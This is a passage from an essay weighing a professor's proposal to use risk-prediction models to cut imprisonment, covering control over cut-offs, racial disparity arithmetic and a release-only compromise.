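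Green and the Houston professor both think that imprisonment does enormous harm, and both recognise that human discretion can undo whatever a score is supposed to achieve. Green sees the problem of discretion as a reason not to rely on scores, but the professor would restrict the discretion instead.

### Where the five elements conflict

Stahly-Butts and Akbar's five elements of a radical reform give a divided verdict on the proposal.

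It does best at shrinking the system, which is its whole purpose. If the estimates are even roughly right, few reforms would release so many people so quickly. The plan for traffic policing is less clear-cut, because it would replace most roadside stops with a large network of cameras. Drivers would have fewer dangerous encounters with armed officers, but a later government might use the cameras to track people.

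It would also greatly improve material conditions for the people released, who could keep their jobs and live with their families. But the simulation holds crime steady partly by jailing high-risk defendants whom judges now release, so some people would lose their freedom because of a prediction, even though fewer people would be in jail overall.

The plan does worse on the other elements. It proposes no other way of keeping people safe, and the professor doubts that the available alternatives could replace much policing. In Eugene, Oregon, for example, a civilian crisis team answered 17% of emergency calls, but fewer than 2% of those calls involved a reported crime. The plan includes little repair, although the parole version would at least reach people already in prison.

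Judges and parole boards would lose some power, as the professor says, but it would go to whoever chose the model and set the cut-off, not to defendants. At present a defendant can try to persuade a judge, and some judges are lenient. Under the strictest version, a single cut-off would decide thousands of cases, and no argument in court could change the result.

The same model could also serve the opposite purpose. About 33% of New York's parolees were arrested again within three years. Laqueur and Copus estimated that a board using their model could cut this to as little as 10% by releasing different people, but just as many as before. A government that cared more about crime than about prisoners could use the model only to reduce rearrests, without releasing more people. Similarly, if the welfare office bought a better fraud model, it could either investigate fewer people or catch more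 misreports with the same 1,000 investigations.

The professor answers that the two sides could strike a deal that brings somewhat less crime and much less imprisonment, and that Democratic cities would probably lean towards releasing people. That may be right for a while. But by the professor's own account, voters in those cities abandoned cuts to the police in 2021 when they became afraid of crime. If they became afraid again, they could move a cut-off much faster than they could build a prison.

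Supporters of the proposal would settle the conflict by counting the people harmed. The article's measure of discrimination, which it calls "bias-impact", starts from the number of Black prisoners above what their share of the population would predict:

excess = N · (s − p)

The excess number of Black prisoners is N(s − p), where N is the number of prisoners, s is the Black share of prisoners and p is the Black share of the population. Suppose a country has a million prisoners, 33% of them Black, and a population that is 12% Black. The excess is 1,000,000 × 0.21 = 210,000. If an algorithm cut the number of prisoners to 100,000 but the Black share rose to 40%, the excess would be 100,000 × 0.28 = 28,000. The racial gap would be larger as a percentage, but 87% fewer people would suffer from it. On this view, keeping 900,000 people in prison for the sake of a better distribution of power would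 be perverse.

This is a strong reply to anyone who judges the proposal only by its racial percentages. It doesn't answer the objection about control, because the formula would give the same result whether a legislature, a company or a dictator set the cut-off.

Green would more likely ask for a law that narrowed the grounds for detention, so that many defendants could go home without anyone predicting what they might do. Abolitionists would add that the people affected should campaign for the law and be strong enough to defend it afterwards. Such a law would take power from courts more securely than a cut-off could. But passing it might take years, while courts could use a model to release people next month.

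One compromise would be to use the scores only to release people. A judge would have to release anyone with a low score but could never use a high score to justify detention. Defendants would gain an enforceable right, and a tougher government would have to change the law before it could use the model to jail more people. However, the promise of no extra crime would no longer hold, because the court couldn't offset new releases by jailing riskier people who now go home. Each additional release would add a little risk. Many abolitionists would probably accept that, but the professor's case for the proposal rests on the belief that voters would not.
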